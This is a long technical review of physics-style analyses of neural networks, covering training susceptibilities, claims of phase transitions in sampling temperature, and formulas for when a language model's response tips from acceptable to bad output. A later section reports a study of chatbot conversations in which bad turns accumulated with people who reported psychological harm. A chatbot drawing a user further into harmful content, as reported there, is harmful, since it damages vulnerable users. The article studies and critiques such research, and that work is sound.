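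The full susceptibility was negative below the middle of the range and positive above it, and shrank towards zero during training. Hitchcock and colleagues took this shrinkage as a sign that the model was becoming accurate over the whole range. They then isolated the contribution of critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to exist given the sites the model has already seen. This contribution was always positive and largest at small h. They inferred that a network learns the most about percolation from grids with small h.

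To test this, they retrained the network on mixtures of grids weighted towards small or large h. They gave each network half of a grid, let it fill in the rest and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. Networks learned to build paths sooner when they had seen more grids with small h, and later when they had seen more with large h. They tested all the networks on the same mixture of grids, so the difference came from the training data.

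We can reach the same prediction without sampling any weights. A model that has learned h but nothing about paths gives every critical site a probability of h, so its loss there is 1.05 at h = 0.35 and 0.51 at h = 0.6. Learning to recognise a critical site therefore reduces the loss at that site by about twice as much at h = 0.35 as at h = 0.6. Hitchcock and colleagues also compared the susceptibility with measures that take less compute. The loss did not vary steadily with h, and the size of its gradient was too noisy to rank the conditions. The dot product between this gradient and the gradient of the loss at critical sites ranked them consistently, though it changed sign twice while the network was learning percolation.

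On an infinite grid, connected paths appear abruptly at h ≈ 0.593. Hitchcock and colleagues saw nothing special near this threshold. They think this is probably because their grid is small, and add that they did not design the experiments to look for critical behaviour. Their data would also tend to hide it, because the threshold lies almost at the top of their range and every training grid contains a path, so the share of grids with a path cannot rise suddenly.

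They also trained a transformer to predict the motion of 64 colliding particles. In this experiment, the push was a shift of the data towards states with stronger collision forces, and the observable was the loss when only the attention heads vary. The susceptibility changed from positive to negative just as the network's predictions for colliding particles improved rapidly. They did not retrain this network on altered data, so the only evidence is that the two changes happened at the same time.

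### A pulse of weight decay

The response to a change in training also depends on chance, such as the order of the data. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, also from November 2026, Truong Xuan Khanh measured how much this response varies when the same network continues training several times. The networks were small transformers learning addition modulo 97, a standard task for studying grokking (a delayed jump in accuracy on unseen examples). Truong tripled the weight decay, the part of each training step that shrinks the weights, for 200 steps and then restored it.

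From each of 114 checkpoints, Truong trained one copy with the pulse and one without, on the same sequence of examples. The response was the difference between their test losses after 500 steps, on a logarithmic scale. Repeating the comparison three times with different sequences separates the variance between checkpoints, V_c, from the variance between repeats, V_r. The reproducibility is

ρ = V_c/(V_c + V_r) = 0.1334/(0.1334 + 0.0094) = 0.934

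The factor by which the pulse changes the test loss differs 2.3-fold between checkpoints for one standard deviation, but only 1.25-fold between repeats. The share of the variance that lies between checkpoints, ρ, had fallen to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and to 0.53 after 2,000, because the variation between repeats grew faster than the variation between checkpoints. A theory that predicts the response from the checkpoint alone could therefore explain at most about 53 per cent of this variance in single responses after 2,000 steps.

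Truong then looked for signs of the future response in 15 descriptors of each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients. Three ordinary measurements, the size of the weights, the training loss and the test loss, account for most of the variation in these descriptors. The remaining variation still predicted how a checkpoint's response differed from the average for its run, and explained up to 17.5 per cent of the variance in runs not used to fit the prediction.

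Finding checkpoints in different runs that will respond alike is harder. When Truong added the descriptors to the ordinary measurements, the average difference in response between matched checkpoints fell by 16.1 per cent. The placebo kept the part of each descriptor that the ordinary measurements predict and shuffled the rest between runs, which breaks its link with the response. The median improvement in 100 placebo runs was 12.9 per cent, and 30 per cent of them did at least as well as the real descriptors. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the descriptors identify equivalent checkpoints. Most of it probably arises because extra variables that correlate with the ordinary measurements help the matching procedure use those measurements better.

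The test could still have missed a weak signal. When Truong added artificial signals of known strength, the test reliably detected only those at least about 7.7 times as strong as the corresponding signal in the real descriptors. A strong signal of this kind is therefore unlikely, but the descriptors may contain some information that carries over between runs.

### Why prediction within a run does not give equivalence

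A descriptor can predict responses perfectly within every run and still match the wrong checkpoints across runs. Suppose that two runs have three checkpoints each:

| | Descriptor | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Run B | 5, 6, 7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |

Within each run, the response rises by 0.1 whenever the descriptor rises by 1. But the closest pair across the runs, with descriptors 3 and 5, has responses of 0.3 and 0.1, which are as far apart as any in the table. Truong's within-run analysis subtracts each run's average, which removes the offset of 4 between the runs, but someone matching checkpoints from different runs has to know that offset.

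A second difficulty is that a distance between checkpoints normally counts all 15 descriptors, while a prediction can use only the one that matters. Two checkpoints may therefore look similar because they agree on the 14 irrelevant descriptors. Truong's matching procedure could adjust the weights of three groups of five descriptors, but not of each descriptor separately.

Truong instead suggests describing a checkpoint by its measured responses to several different pushes. The test would be whether those responses predict how the network reacts to a new push, but Truong has not yet run it.

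## Sampling temperature and claims of criticality in generated text

A user can change a language model's sampling temperature without retraining it, much as a physicist can change the temperature of the heat bath around a magnet. At low temperatures, the model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, and its text tends to repeat itself. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, had two small models continue *Moby-Dick*. At T = 0.1, one of them kept cycling through a man, a whale and a ship, each time with the words "in the act of devouring". At T = 2.8, the other's text ended in broken words and stray punctuation. At temperatures in between, the models wrote readable prose.

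A magnet passes from order to disorder at a critical temperature, where the correlations between spins fall off as a power of distance. Correlations between words in human texts also follow a power law. Several groups have therefore looked for a critical temperature in language models, and some conclude that natural language is critical. The transition in a magnet sharpens as the magnet grows, so a transition in generated text should sharpen as the text gets longer, since length is the natural measure of a text's size.

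### Correlations between parts of speech

In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima label each word with its part of speech and measure how strongly a proper noun at one position predicts another further on. The first version, from 2024, covered GPT-2 and Pythia with sequences of 512 labels. The June 2026 revision uses 10,000 texts for each temperature and length, and sequences of up to 1,024 labels.

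In Pythia-160M at T = 0.4, the correlation levels off at a positive value as the distance between words grows. At T = 1.6 it falls quickly towards zero. At T = 1 it follows a power law with an exponent of about −0.2, so a tenfold increase in distance lowers it by only about 37 per cent.

The main test uses the integrated correlation

τ = N Var(s)

where N is the length of the text and s is the share of proper nouns in it. Apart from a factor of 1/T, this is the magnet's susceptibility per spin. If the labels were independent, Var(s) would fall as 1/N and τ would not depend on length. Nakaishi and colleagues found that τ grows in proportion to N below T ≈ 1 and levels off above it. The result also held for Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, for models of five other languages, and for a cruder coding that records only which characters are spaces. It was absent at the start of training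 and appeared after about 128 of the 143,000 steps.

This finite-size test uses the right variable, but long-lasting loops alone can produce a positive result. Suppose that half the texts repeat a phrase in which 40 per cent of the words are proper nouns, and the other half repeat a phrase with none. The variance of s is then 0.04 at any length, so τ is 41 at N = 1,024 and doubles whenever N doubles. The low-temperature phase is real only if such differences between texts would persist in texts of unlimited length.

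Nakaishi and colleagues also report that Pythia predicts real text best at T = 1, and count this as evidence that natural language is critical. But training minimises the prediction loss at exactly T = 1, so a well-trained model should predict text best there, whatever the temperature of its transition.

Mikhaylovskiy measured correlations over longer distances. In both models, the periodic loops disappeared between T = 0.7 and T = 1, and correlations at these temperatures followed power laws up to about 2,000 words. Over 6,000 words, the texts from Qwen2.5-1.5B showed no clear power law at any temperature. At a critical point, the power law should extend as far as the text's length allows. But the experiment used ten texts per temperature and temperature steps of 0.3, so it could have missed a narrow critical range.

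### Energies and susceptibilities from embeddings

Another approach treats each token's embedding as a spin. The O(N) model generalises the Ising model to spins that are vectors with N components. In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), Sun and Haghighat define the energy of a text with L tokens as

E = −(1/L) |t₁ + t₂ + … + t_L|²

where tᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token. The published formula has no minus sign, but the reported energies are negative and require one. The energy is low when the embeddings point in similar directions, as they do when a text repeats itself.

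Sun and Haghighat generated texts of 1,024 tokens with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The energy rose with temperature up to about T = 1.2, where the curve bent sharply. From the curve's shape below this point, they obtained exponents between 0.49 and 0.62, which correspond to a spatial dimension between 5.9 and 7.3 in the theory of the O(N) model. The fit is a weak test of the theory, because the formula relating the two gives a dimension above four for any exponent between 0 and 1. They varied model size but kept text length fixed, so they could not check whether the bend sharpens in longer texts.

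Above T = 1.2, the energy fell again in models with up to 3 billion weights but stayed high in those with 7 billion or more. Sun and Haghighat describe this as a second transition, at which models become able to recognise that they are producing nonsense. A simpler explanation may be a difference in how the models store embeddings. At very high temperatures the tokens are independent random draws from the vocabulary, so the energy depends only on the text's length and the embedding table. Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion weights use the same table to read tokens and to score them, while the larger ones use two separate tables.

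*Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses each text's average embedding as the order parameter. Its susceptibility is the text length times the variance of this average between texts, so it is closely related to τ. The susceptibility peaked near T = 1.4 in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, using 1,000 texts at each temperature.

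A peak of this kind can occur without a critical point. At T = 0, every text from a given prompt is identical, so the variance is zero. At very high temperatures, each text is an average over many independent tokens, so texts again differ little. At temperatures in between, texts can differ in subject and wording, which raises the variance.

At a critical point, the susceptibility peak should keep growing as the texts get longer. Ruan and colleagues instead report that the curve converges as the texts grow from 100 to 300 tokens, and present this as a sign that the signal is stable. With their fitted exponent of about 0.1, moving ten times closer to the peak temperature raises the susceptibility by only 26 per cent, whereas the mean-field magnet's response would grow tenfold. They caution that text generation is not an equilibrium process, and that the resemblance to a continuous transition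 needs further study.

### Distances between output distributions

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold et al., 2024) presents a method that doesn't require choosing an order parameter. The method measures how well an ideal classifier could tell whether a text was generated with a setting just below or just above a given value. A peak in this measure marks a rapid change in the output.

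The method detects any rapid change. When the prompt was just an integer, the output of the Pythia models changed sharply between the prompts 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokeniser splits numbers from 2021 upwards into two tokens. A peak at some temperature is therefore not enough evidence of a phase transition on its own.

Arnold and colleagues generated continuations of one prompt with Pythia-70M, all ten tokens long, and found peaks at T ≈ 0.02 and T ≈ 0.5. A single choice between two tokens with nearly equal logits could account for the lower peak. The heat capacity of such a choice peaks at a temperature of about 0.42 times the logit difference, so a difference of 0.05 would produce a peak near 0.02.

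In the same region, the heat capacity became negative, meaning that the average energy fell as the temperature rose. If whole texts followed a Boltzmann distribution, the heat capacity would be Var(E)/T² and could not be negative, but it can be when the model samples one token at a time. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and the one with the lower energy, by 0.05, leads to a continuation whose energy is higher by 2. At T = 0 the model always picks that token. At T = 0.2 it picks the other one 44 per cent of the time, which lowers the average energy by about 0.85.

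| Study | Quantity | Size varied | Temperature of the change | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakaishi and colleagues | Variance in the share of proper nouns | Text length | 1 | Grows with length below, levels off above |
| Mikhaylovskiy | Periodicity of the text | None | 0.7–1 | Not tested |
| Sun and Haghighat | Energy from embeddings | Number of weights | 1.2 | Curve changes shape at 7 billion |
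| Ruan and colleagues | Variance of the average embedding | Number of weights, text length | 1.4 | Peak higher in larger models, converges with length |
| Arnold and colleagues | Distance between output distributions | None | 0.02 and 0.5 | Not tested |

The temperatures differ partly because the models and prompts differ. But a single transition in one system should appear at the same temperature in every quantity that responds to it, and nobody has yet measured all of these quantities on the same texts.

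### Words drawn by frequency alone

Arnold and colleagues also tested a sampler that draws words by their overall frequency, regardless of context. It showed a transition like the one at T ≈ 0.5. Because its words do not interact, they cannot undergo a collective change as the text grows longer. Arnold and colleagues compare the peak to the Schottky anomaly, a bump in the heat capacity of any system with a limited number of energy levels, and consider "crossover" the better term.

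This effect can be strong. By Zipf's law, a word's probability is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is its frequency rank. Sampling words independently at temperature T makes it proportional to r^(−1/T). With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the 100 most common words make up 99 per cent of the text at T = 0.5, 46 per cent at T = 1 and 4 per cent at T = 2. Text made of independent words therefore also changes from repetitive to scattered around T = 1. The change becomes sharper with a larger vocabulary, but not with a longer text.

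This also weakens a later argument for the transition. *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2025) takes the temperatures at which generated texts obey these laws as independent confirmation of a phase transition. But the frequency-only sampler also departs from Zipf's law as soon as T moves away from 1, because its Zipf exponent is 1/T.

### Power laws from a hierarchy

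The second null model keeps long-range structure but removes the neural network. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (October 2026), Kühn and Rosenow generate sequences from a tree. One symbol at the top produces two symbols, each of these produces two more, and after ten rounds the sequence has 1,024 tokens. Because Kühn and Rosenow know the rules, they can calculate the exact probability of every next token and sample at any temperature, as a perfectly trained language model would.

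The mutual information between two tokens, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other, followed a power law in the distance between them at every temperature tested. Raising the temperature smoothly weakened the correlations and made the decay steeper. There was no plateau at low temperature and no clear switch to exponential decay at high temperature. Versions of the language with forbidden combinations gave the same result. The evidence is weakest at high temperatures, where sampling noise left as few as three points for a fit.

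The explanation lies in the shape of the tree. Two tokens r positions apart typically share an ancestor about log₂ r levels up, so the path between them through the tree has about 2 log₂ r steps. If every step multiplies the correlation by a factor q, the correlation is

q^(2 log₂ r) = r^(2 log₂ q)

which is a power law for any q between 0 and 1. With q = 0.9, the exponent is −0.30. Kühn and Rosenow derive this for an Ising magnet on a tree and offer it as an interpretation, because sampling temperature does not correspond exactly to the magnet's temperature.

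A power law is therefore not evidence of criticality in a language with hierarchical structure. The same tree also complicates the evidence from τ. In long texts, doubling the length multiplies τ by about 2q² when 2q² is above 1, and hardly changes τ otherwise. So τ grows with length when q is above 0.71 and levels off when q is below it. In texts of only 1,024 words, the factor of 1.88 for q = 0.97 would be hard to distinguish from the factor of 2 for linear growth. The plateau in the correlations that Nakaishi and colleagues observed at T = 0.4 is better evidence of order, because the tree's correlations never reach a plateau. Kühn and Rosenow stress that their result does not rule out a transition in trained models.

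Some artificial languages have phase transitions, but these are driven by the randomness of the grammar, not the sampling temperature. DeGiuli argued for a transition in a model whose grammar rules have random weights, while *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model* (2021) found only a smooth crossover. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) reconciles the two results. It shows that the change is smooth for any finite number N of hidden grammatical symbols, but becomes sharp if N goes to infinity while the grammar's temperature falls as 1/log N. In *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, where rules depend on neighbouring symbols, correlations follow a power law throughout the phase below the transition, so a power law does not reveal exactly where the transition is.

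### How long a loop lasts

Whether the repetitive phase survives in very long texts depends on how models leave loops. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats a loop as a well from which random sampling can free the model. If the next token in the loop leads its best competitor by a logit difference Δ, the chance of leaving at each step is about exp(−Δ/T). Over N tokens, an escape becomes likely when N exp(−Δ/T) reaches 1, or

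T ≈ Δ/ln N

With Δ = 7, this temperature is 1.0 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.5 for a million tokens. In GPT-2 and Pythia, Farid found that Δ grows as the loop repeats and then levels off, and that the temperature needed to leave a loop falls as 1/ln N. If Δ kept growing, the model could stay in a loop forever.

A general argument supports the same conclusion. A model with a fixed context window has a finite number of possible contexts, and at any temperature above zero it gives every token some probability. Its text is therefore a Markov chain in which the influence of the starting text eventually fades and correlations decay exponentially at long distances. So τ must level off at every such temperature if the text is long enough. A sharp transition could exist only in a limit where the context window also grows.

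A model may need to generate far more text than is practical before it reaches its long-run distribution. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), a toy model at T = 0.2 changed too slowly to reach that distribution, but at T = 2 it got there in 30 steps. In short texts, a slow chain looks like an ordered phase. So although the change near T = 1 in Pythia is well established for texts of about a thousand words, it has not been established that the change is a phase transition.

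### A grid of language models

In De Nobili's experiment of May 2026, copies of a language model on a grid answered yes or no. It is the best example of how to test a claim of criticality, because it measured the interactions between the copies as well as the peak. Half the runs swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" to offset the models' preference for one word. The grids were up to 24 copies on a side, or 35 for one model, and the experiment took about a billion model calls.

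The susceptibility peaked in all three models, and each peak grew with the size of the grid. The table gives the exponent of this growth for each model, along with the fitted coupling and bias. An Ising magnet at its critical point has an exponent of 1.75, a coupling of 0.44 and no bias.

| Model | Peak temperature | Exponent | Coupling | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.1:8b | 0.4–0.5 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 0.35 at the lowest temperature | 2.8 at the lowest temperature |
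| phi4-mini:3.8b | 0.2 | 1.75 ± 0.13 | About 0 | Falls from 2.7 to nearly 0 by T ≈ 0.3 |
| mistral:7b | 1.0–1.2 | 2.01 ± 0.04 | 0.1–0.2, uncertain | 1.3 at T = 0.4, then declines slowly |

De Nobili rejects Ising criticality for several reasons. Systems in the same universality class share their exponents, but the measured exponents differ. The bias, which acts as a magnetic field, far exceeds the coupling in every model, and a magnet in such a field has a crossover rather than a continuous transition. Grids with odd and even side lengths also gave different exponents, which suggests that the copies may never reach equilibrium.

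These reasons do not explain why the peaks grew. De Nobili attributes Mistral's exponent of 2 to ordinary independent fluctuations, but these would not make the susceptibility grow at all. The swapped runs offer a better explanation. At Mistral's peak, the average answer is about 1.0 with one labelling and −0.5 with the other. The analysis pools the absolute values, 1.0 and 0.5, whose variance is 0.0625. If these averages also hold on the largest grid, this difference alone contributes

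1,225 × 0.0625/1.2 ≈ 64

to a reported peak of about 80, and it grows in proportion to N, which gives an exponent of 2.

A much smaller difference would produce an intermediate exponent. For independent copies at T = 0.2 with average answers of about 0.6 and 0.7, the pooled susceptibility would grow with an exponent of about 1.0 between sides of 10 and 24. Calculating the susceptibility separately for each labelling and each run would show how much of the growth remains. De Nobili's conclusion that the copies are not critical is based on the measured bias and coupling, so it would stand either way.

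### From temperature to decisions

Temperature does not change which of two tokens has the higher score in a given context. It changes how often the model draws the lower-scoring one. For a choice with logit difference m, the probability p of the first token responds to temperature at the rate

dp/dT = −m p(1 − p)/T²

Apart from T, this depends only on m. Suppose two networks both have m = 1, but their sensitivities have lengths 0.5 and 5. Their temperature curves are identical, yet the push predicted to flip the decision has length 2 in the first network and 0.2 in the second. A peak in the temperature curve can therefore show the temperature at which outputs vary most, but not which direction in activation space is fragile.

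Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, had to look for such a direction separately. They first sorted 12,000 texts from 11 models into repetitive and varied ones. The varied texts became the majority at temperatures between 0.43 and 0.56, depending on the model, but this crossing gave no information about the activations. They describe the crossing as a population inversion with an entropy maximum, though the entropy of any two-way split peaks when the halves are equal.

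To find the direction, they compared the average hidden states of the most and least repetitive texts from Llama-3.1-70B. In new texts, the position along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.93 with repetition, and 0.57 after they removed the effect of temperature. They then pushed the hidden state along this direction during generation. At T = 1, the strongest push raised the share of repeated four-word sequences by 0.26, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.10 to 0.43.

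They also tried pushes along four perpendicular directions. Across all the pushes, the change in repetition correlated at 0.20 with the immediate shift along the original direction, but at 0.84 with the shift measured later in the text. Much of the effect therefore builds up as the model processes its own output. The direction controls how repetitive the text is as a whole. Finding the shortest push that flips a particular token would still require the gradient of that token's logit difference.

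## Formulas for when a response switches course

A language model can begin a response well and then start to repeat itself, make errors or give harmful advice, even at temperatures near zero. The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo have derived a formula for the number of acceptable outputs before the first bad one. A separate theory, of critical windows, describes short stretches of text in which some feature of the response, such as the answer to a math problem, becomes fixed.

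### A weighted average that drifts

*Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) starts from a simplified attention head. The head averages the vectors of all tokens so far, weighting each in proportion to the exponential of its dot product with the last token's vector. The next token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with this average. A real head first multiplies the vectors by learned matrices, which this one omits.

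Suppose that the prompt is a single token A and that only two outputs are possible, an acceptable one, B, and a bad one, D. After n copies of B, the average is

c = [exp(A·B) A + n exp(B·B) B]/Z

where Z makes the weights add up to 1. The logit difference between B and D is m = c·B − c·D, or

m = [exp(A·B) A·(B − D) − n exp(B·B) B·(D − B)]/Z

If the prompt favours B, the first term is positive. If B·D is also larger than B·B, every new B moves m towards zero, and D wins once n exceeds

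n* = [A·(B − D)/B·(D − B)] exp(A·B − B·B)

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, give an example with A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500). The prompt favours B by 0.143, each B favours D by 0.038, and the exponential is 0.70, so n* ≈ 2.65. The switch should come after three copies of B, and a step-by-step calculation agrees:

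| Copies of B so far | Weight on A | Score of B | Score of D | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.314 | 0.171 | B |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.525 | 0.488 | B |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.580 | 0.571 | B |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.605 | 0.608 | D |

This agreement confirms the algebra, because the formula solves the same equations that define the head.

In a longer prompt, each token P adds the term exp(P·B) P·(B − D) to the numerator. Placing C = (0.2, 0.2) before A makes the response switch earlier, after one B, while C = (−0.2, −0.2) delays the switch until after four Bs. A token perpendicular to both B and D has no effect. Johnson and Huo assume that polite words are nearly perpendicular to the subject of the conversation, and conclude that saying "please" to a chatbot hardly matters.

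The condition B·D > B·B can hold only if D is a longer vector than B. If the two had equal length, B·D could not exceed B·B, so repeating B could never favour D. Small changes in the vectors can greatly change the number of copies of B needed for the switch. Lowering the first coordinate of D from 0.866 to 0.830 raises that number from three to 14, and at 0.820 the switch never happens.

### From one head to many layers

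Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the calculation to a stack of layers. They keep attention and the residual stream but remove the feed-forward blocks and the normalisation. Without learned matrices, the vector at each position is then always a mixture of A and B, apart from its length. D wins when the share of A falls below

B·(D − B)/[A·(B − D) + B·(D − B)]

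which is 0.209 in the example. In the table, the weight on A passes this value between the second and third copies of B.

The residual stream changes when the response switches. A layer adds its average to the vector already at the last position, which is B, and this halves the share of A. After the first B, A's share is 0.206 instead of 0.41, so a single layer already switches to D. Further layers delay the switch, because earlier positions contain more of the prompt and pass some of it on. In Huo and Johnson's calculations, the delay levels off after about five layers. The vectors grow from layer to layer, so attention concentrates on fewer tokens.

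The threshold holds for any number of layers, but finding when a text reaches it requires the attention weights in every layer. In a trained model these depend on the learned matrices and the text, and one gets them by running the model. Huo and Johnson therefore use a coarser description for real models, in which vectors stand for whole phrases. They average the activations of all the tokens in the conversation so far, at the second-to-last layer, and call the result C. B and D are similar averages over six example phrases each, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat". The sign of

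x = C·(D − B)

then predicts whether the next output will be bad (positive) or good (negative).

This step is a different kind of approximation from the others. x measures which set of example phrases the conversation resembles more, with longer vectors counting for more. It is not the logit difference between any two tokens, because a transformer computes its next-token logits from the final activation at the last position, not from an average over positions one layer earlier.

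### Tests on language models

Huo and Johnson ran GPT-2 in full, without its feed-forward blocks, and with attention alone. The output of all three versions switched to repetition, although the words differed and the timing could shift. Attention alone can therefore produce a switch, but the experiment does not show that attention causes the switches in the full model.

They also measured how widely attention was spread in each layer of GPT-2 on 360 prompts. Then, one layer at a time, they made every token attend only to itself. This changed the pattern of repetition least in layers where attention was already concentrated on a few tokens. In layers where attention was widely spread, the text often collapsed into a single repeated token. The spread of attention affects repetition, but this experiment did not compare a predicted switching step with an observed one.

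In February 2026, Johnson and Huo tested the formula in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. They asked six models with 124 to 410 million weights three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. They used the same example phrases for every model and fitted nothing to the outputs. The formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and question.

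That result is weaker than it sounds, because the prediction and the observation use the same test for an immediate switch. The formula predicts "immediate" if x is positive or zero after the first generated token, and the observed switch is the first step at which x is positive or zero as the text continues. Agreement on immediate switches is therefore largely built in. Always guessing "immediate" would have been right 13 times, which leaves only five cases in which the formula had to predict a delay.

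The generated text provides a more independent check. Johnson and Huo split the output, including answers to a control question, into 704 sentences. The language model Claude labelled each one good or bad, in complete agreement with human labels. The labels matched the geometry on whether bad output occurred in 16 of the 18 combinations. The two exceptions involved sentences such as "The Earth is not flat", which the geometry classified as bad because they share most of their words with the false claim. But the "bad" label also covered off-topic and garbled text, which models this small readily produce.

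In May, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) added Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, and reported 19 correct out of 21 combinations. Huo and Johnson gave the same figure in July. Eighteen of the 21 combinations were already in the February results, so the February, May and July reports are not independent confirmations.

The prediction depends heavily on the layer where x is measured. In Pythia-12B, x for the flat Earth question was slightly negative in the early layers, which would have predicted a good answer. It then turned positive and grew to 405 times its early size, compared with 25 times for a question about the capital of France. These ratios are hard to interpret because x starts close to zero. The prediction uses the second-to-last layer after the model has already produced a token, so it gives almost no advance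 warning of an immediate switch.

The May paper also tests the formula on a complete transformer block with artificial weights. In 40 of 50 runs, D appeared at step 5, one step later than the formula predicts. But the block's attention matrices were the simplified head's matrices plus a little random noise, so the test covers only small departures from the theory.

| Test | Fixed in advance | Fitted | Result |
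|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified head (August 2025) | All vectors | Nothing | Exact |
| Artificial transformer block (May 2026) | Vectors, size of the noise | Nothing | Step 5.1 on average; predicted step 4 |
| 18 combinations (February 2026) | Example phrases, layer | Nothing | 16 correct; constant guess 13 |
| 21 combinations (May and July 2026) | Example phrases, layer | Nothing | 19 correct |
| 207,443 chatbot turns (May 2026) | Expected order of three effects | Size of each effect | Order as expected |

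### Conversations with chatbots

The last row of the table covers Stanford's "Delusional Spirals" corpus of chat logs. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot turns from 3,278 conversations with 19 people who had reported psychological harm. Their theory implies that the share of bad content so far should affect the next turn most, that a bad user message just before it should also have an effect, and that conversation length should have none. A regression gave odds ratios of 4.7 for the share of bad content, 2.7 for a bad user message and 1.04 for length, where 1 means no effect.

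This analysis uses no activations. As Johnson and Huo acknowledge, Stanford's message labels supply both the predictors and the outcome, so the result concerns a pattern of behaviour, not the geometry that is supposed to explain it. They also say the result confirms a prediction from April 2025, eleven months before the corpus appeared. The main text of the April paper gives the formula for a single head and its dependence on the prompt, but does not state these three predictions.

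A simpler explanation is that a conversation about a delusion tends to stay on that subject. Earlier bad turns would then predict later ones, and the whole history would predict them better than the latest message. Johnson and Huo reject this because they think it implies equal odds ratios for the history and the latest message. But an odds ratio depends on the unit of its predictor, and a share of past content has a different unit from a single yes-or-no event. They also found that bad turns cluster within conversations far more than they do after random shuffling. This rules out a constant rate of bad turns in each conversation, but a subject that comes and goes could still produce the clustering.

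### What the spin language adds

In *Capturing AI's Attention* (2025), Huo and Johnson describe attention as a magnet. Each token vector is a spin, the energy of a pair of spins is minus their dot product, and the attention weights are Boltzmann probabilities at temperature 1. The average c is the magnetisation.

The derivation of n* does not depend on the analogy with spins. It uses a weighted average and two dot products, and Z, the only quantity with a role in thermal physics, drops out of the condition m = 0. The earlier tokens in the simplified head stay fixed, unlike spins in a magnet, which act on each other until they reach equilibrium. The switch is a change in the sign of m, and no collective effect makes it sharper as the system grows. Learned matrices weaken the analogy further, because the score of one token attending to another generally changes if the two swap places, whereas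 two spins share a single interaction energy.

Huo and Johnson likewise compare their many-layer formula to a sum over paths in quantum physics, since a signal can pass through or skip the attention in each layer. Multiplying out the layers gives 2¹² = 4,096 terms for a 12-layer model with one head per layer, but this expansion is ordinary algebra that works for any network with a residual stream. The analogy has led to some proposed designs. *Capturing AI's Attention* proposes attention with three-spin interactions, and the August 2025 paper proposes widening the gap between the two leading candidates when it becomes too small. The second idea improved GPT-2 on a simple benchmark, though it requires only the candidates' scores, not the analogy.

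Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), who are outside the group, tested the magnet picture in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*. For each of GPT-2's 144 heads, they multiplied the head's output by the difference between the vectors of a right and a wrong answer, and compared the result with the model's logit difference on 20 prompts. The strongest correlation was about −0.70, so that head tended to oppose the model's preference. If all 144 heads were unrelated to the outcome, the strongest correlation would still be this strong about 10 per cent of the time.

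Bhattacharjee and Lee also removed this head on one prompt, which changed the logit difference only from −0.85 to −0.88. Removing a control head changed it to −1.72. They present their ablations as confirming a causal link, but these numbers do not support one for the head they identified. Their calculation is close to an existing measure, a head's direct contribution to the logits, which does not depend on treating tokens as spins.

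### Critical windows

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, work with the probabilities of whole texts. They assume that a model's responses form a mixture of groups, such as right and wrong answers, and ask how much of a response one must read to know its group. In their experiment, they cut off the end of a finished response and have the same model write a new ending. If the new response nearly always belongs to the same group as the original, the text they kept had already determined the group.

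The theorem concerns a group of responses and a larger group that contains it, for example stories about cats and stories about pets. It measures the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. Suppose that, at some cut, the openings of cat stories and pet stories differ by at most ε, while those of pet stories and all other texts differ by at least 1 − ε². New endings for cat stories then produce a distribution that differs from that of all pet stories by at most

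ε[1 + max(1, W)/√2]

where W is the probability of all other texts divided by the probability of pet stories. In other words, the text so far has settled on a pet but not yet on a cat. The critical window is the stretch in which it goes from there to settling on a cat.

The proof requires no assumptions about the network or its activations, and it also covers image generators that start from noise. Its bound is useful mainly for common groups. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.17 if pet stories make up at least half of all texts, but 0.74 if they make up a tenth. There may be no suitable cut, and the theorem does not imply that a window is short.

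Li and colleagues work out examples to show that windows can be short. In one, solving a problem is a random walk that steps towards the solution with probability 0.5 + Δ in a strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in a weak one. The width of the window is proportional to 1/Δ² and does not depend on the length of the walk. But the window can still be long in absolute terms, about 500 steps by their formula when Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

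The first test of the theory used a prompt that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fill in five blanks in a fixed order, with answers such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". The start of a response was kept and the rest regenerated. Over 10,000 generations, the probability of getting the same answers jumped exactly where the kept text first revealed each choice. These locations were fixed in advance, but the test was unlikely to fail, because once the kept text contains "Pirate", every new ending has that answer.

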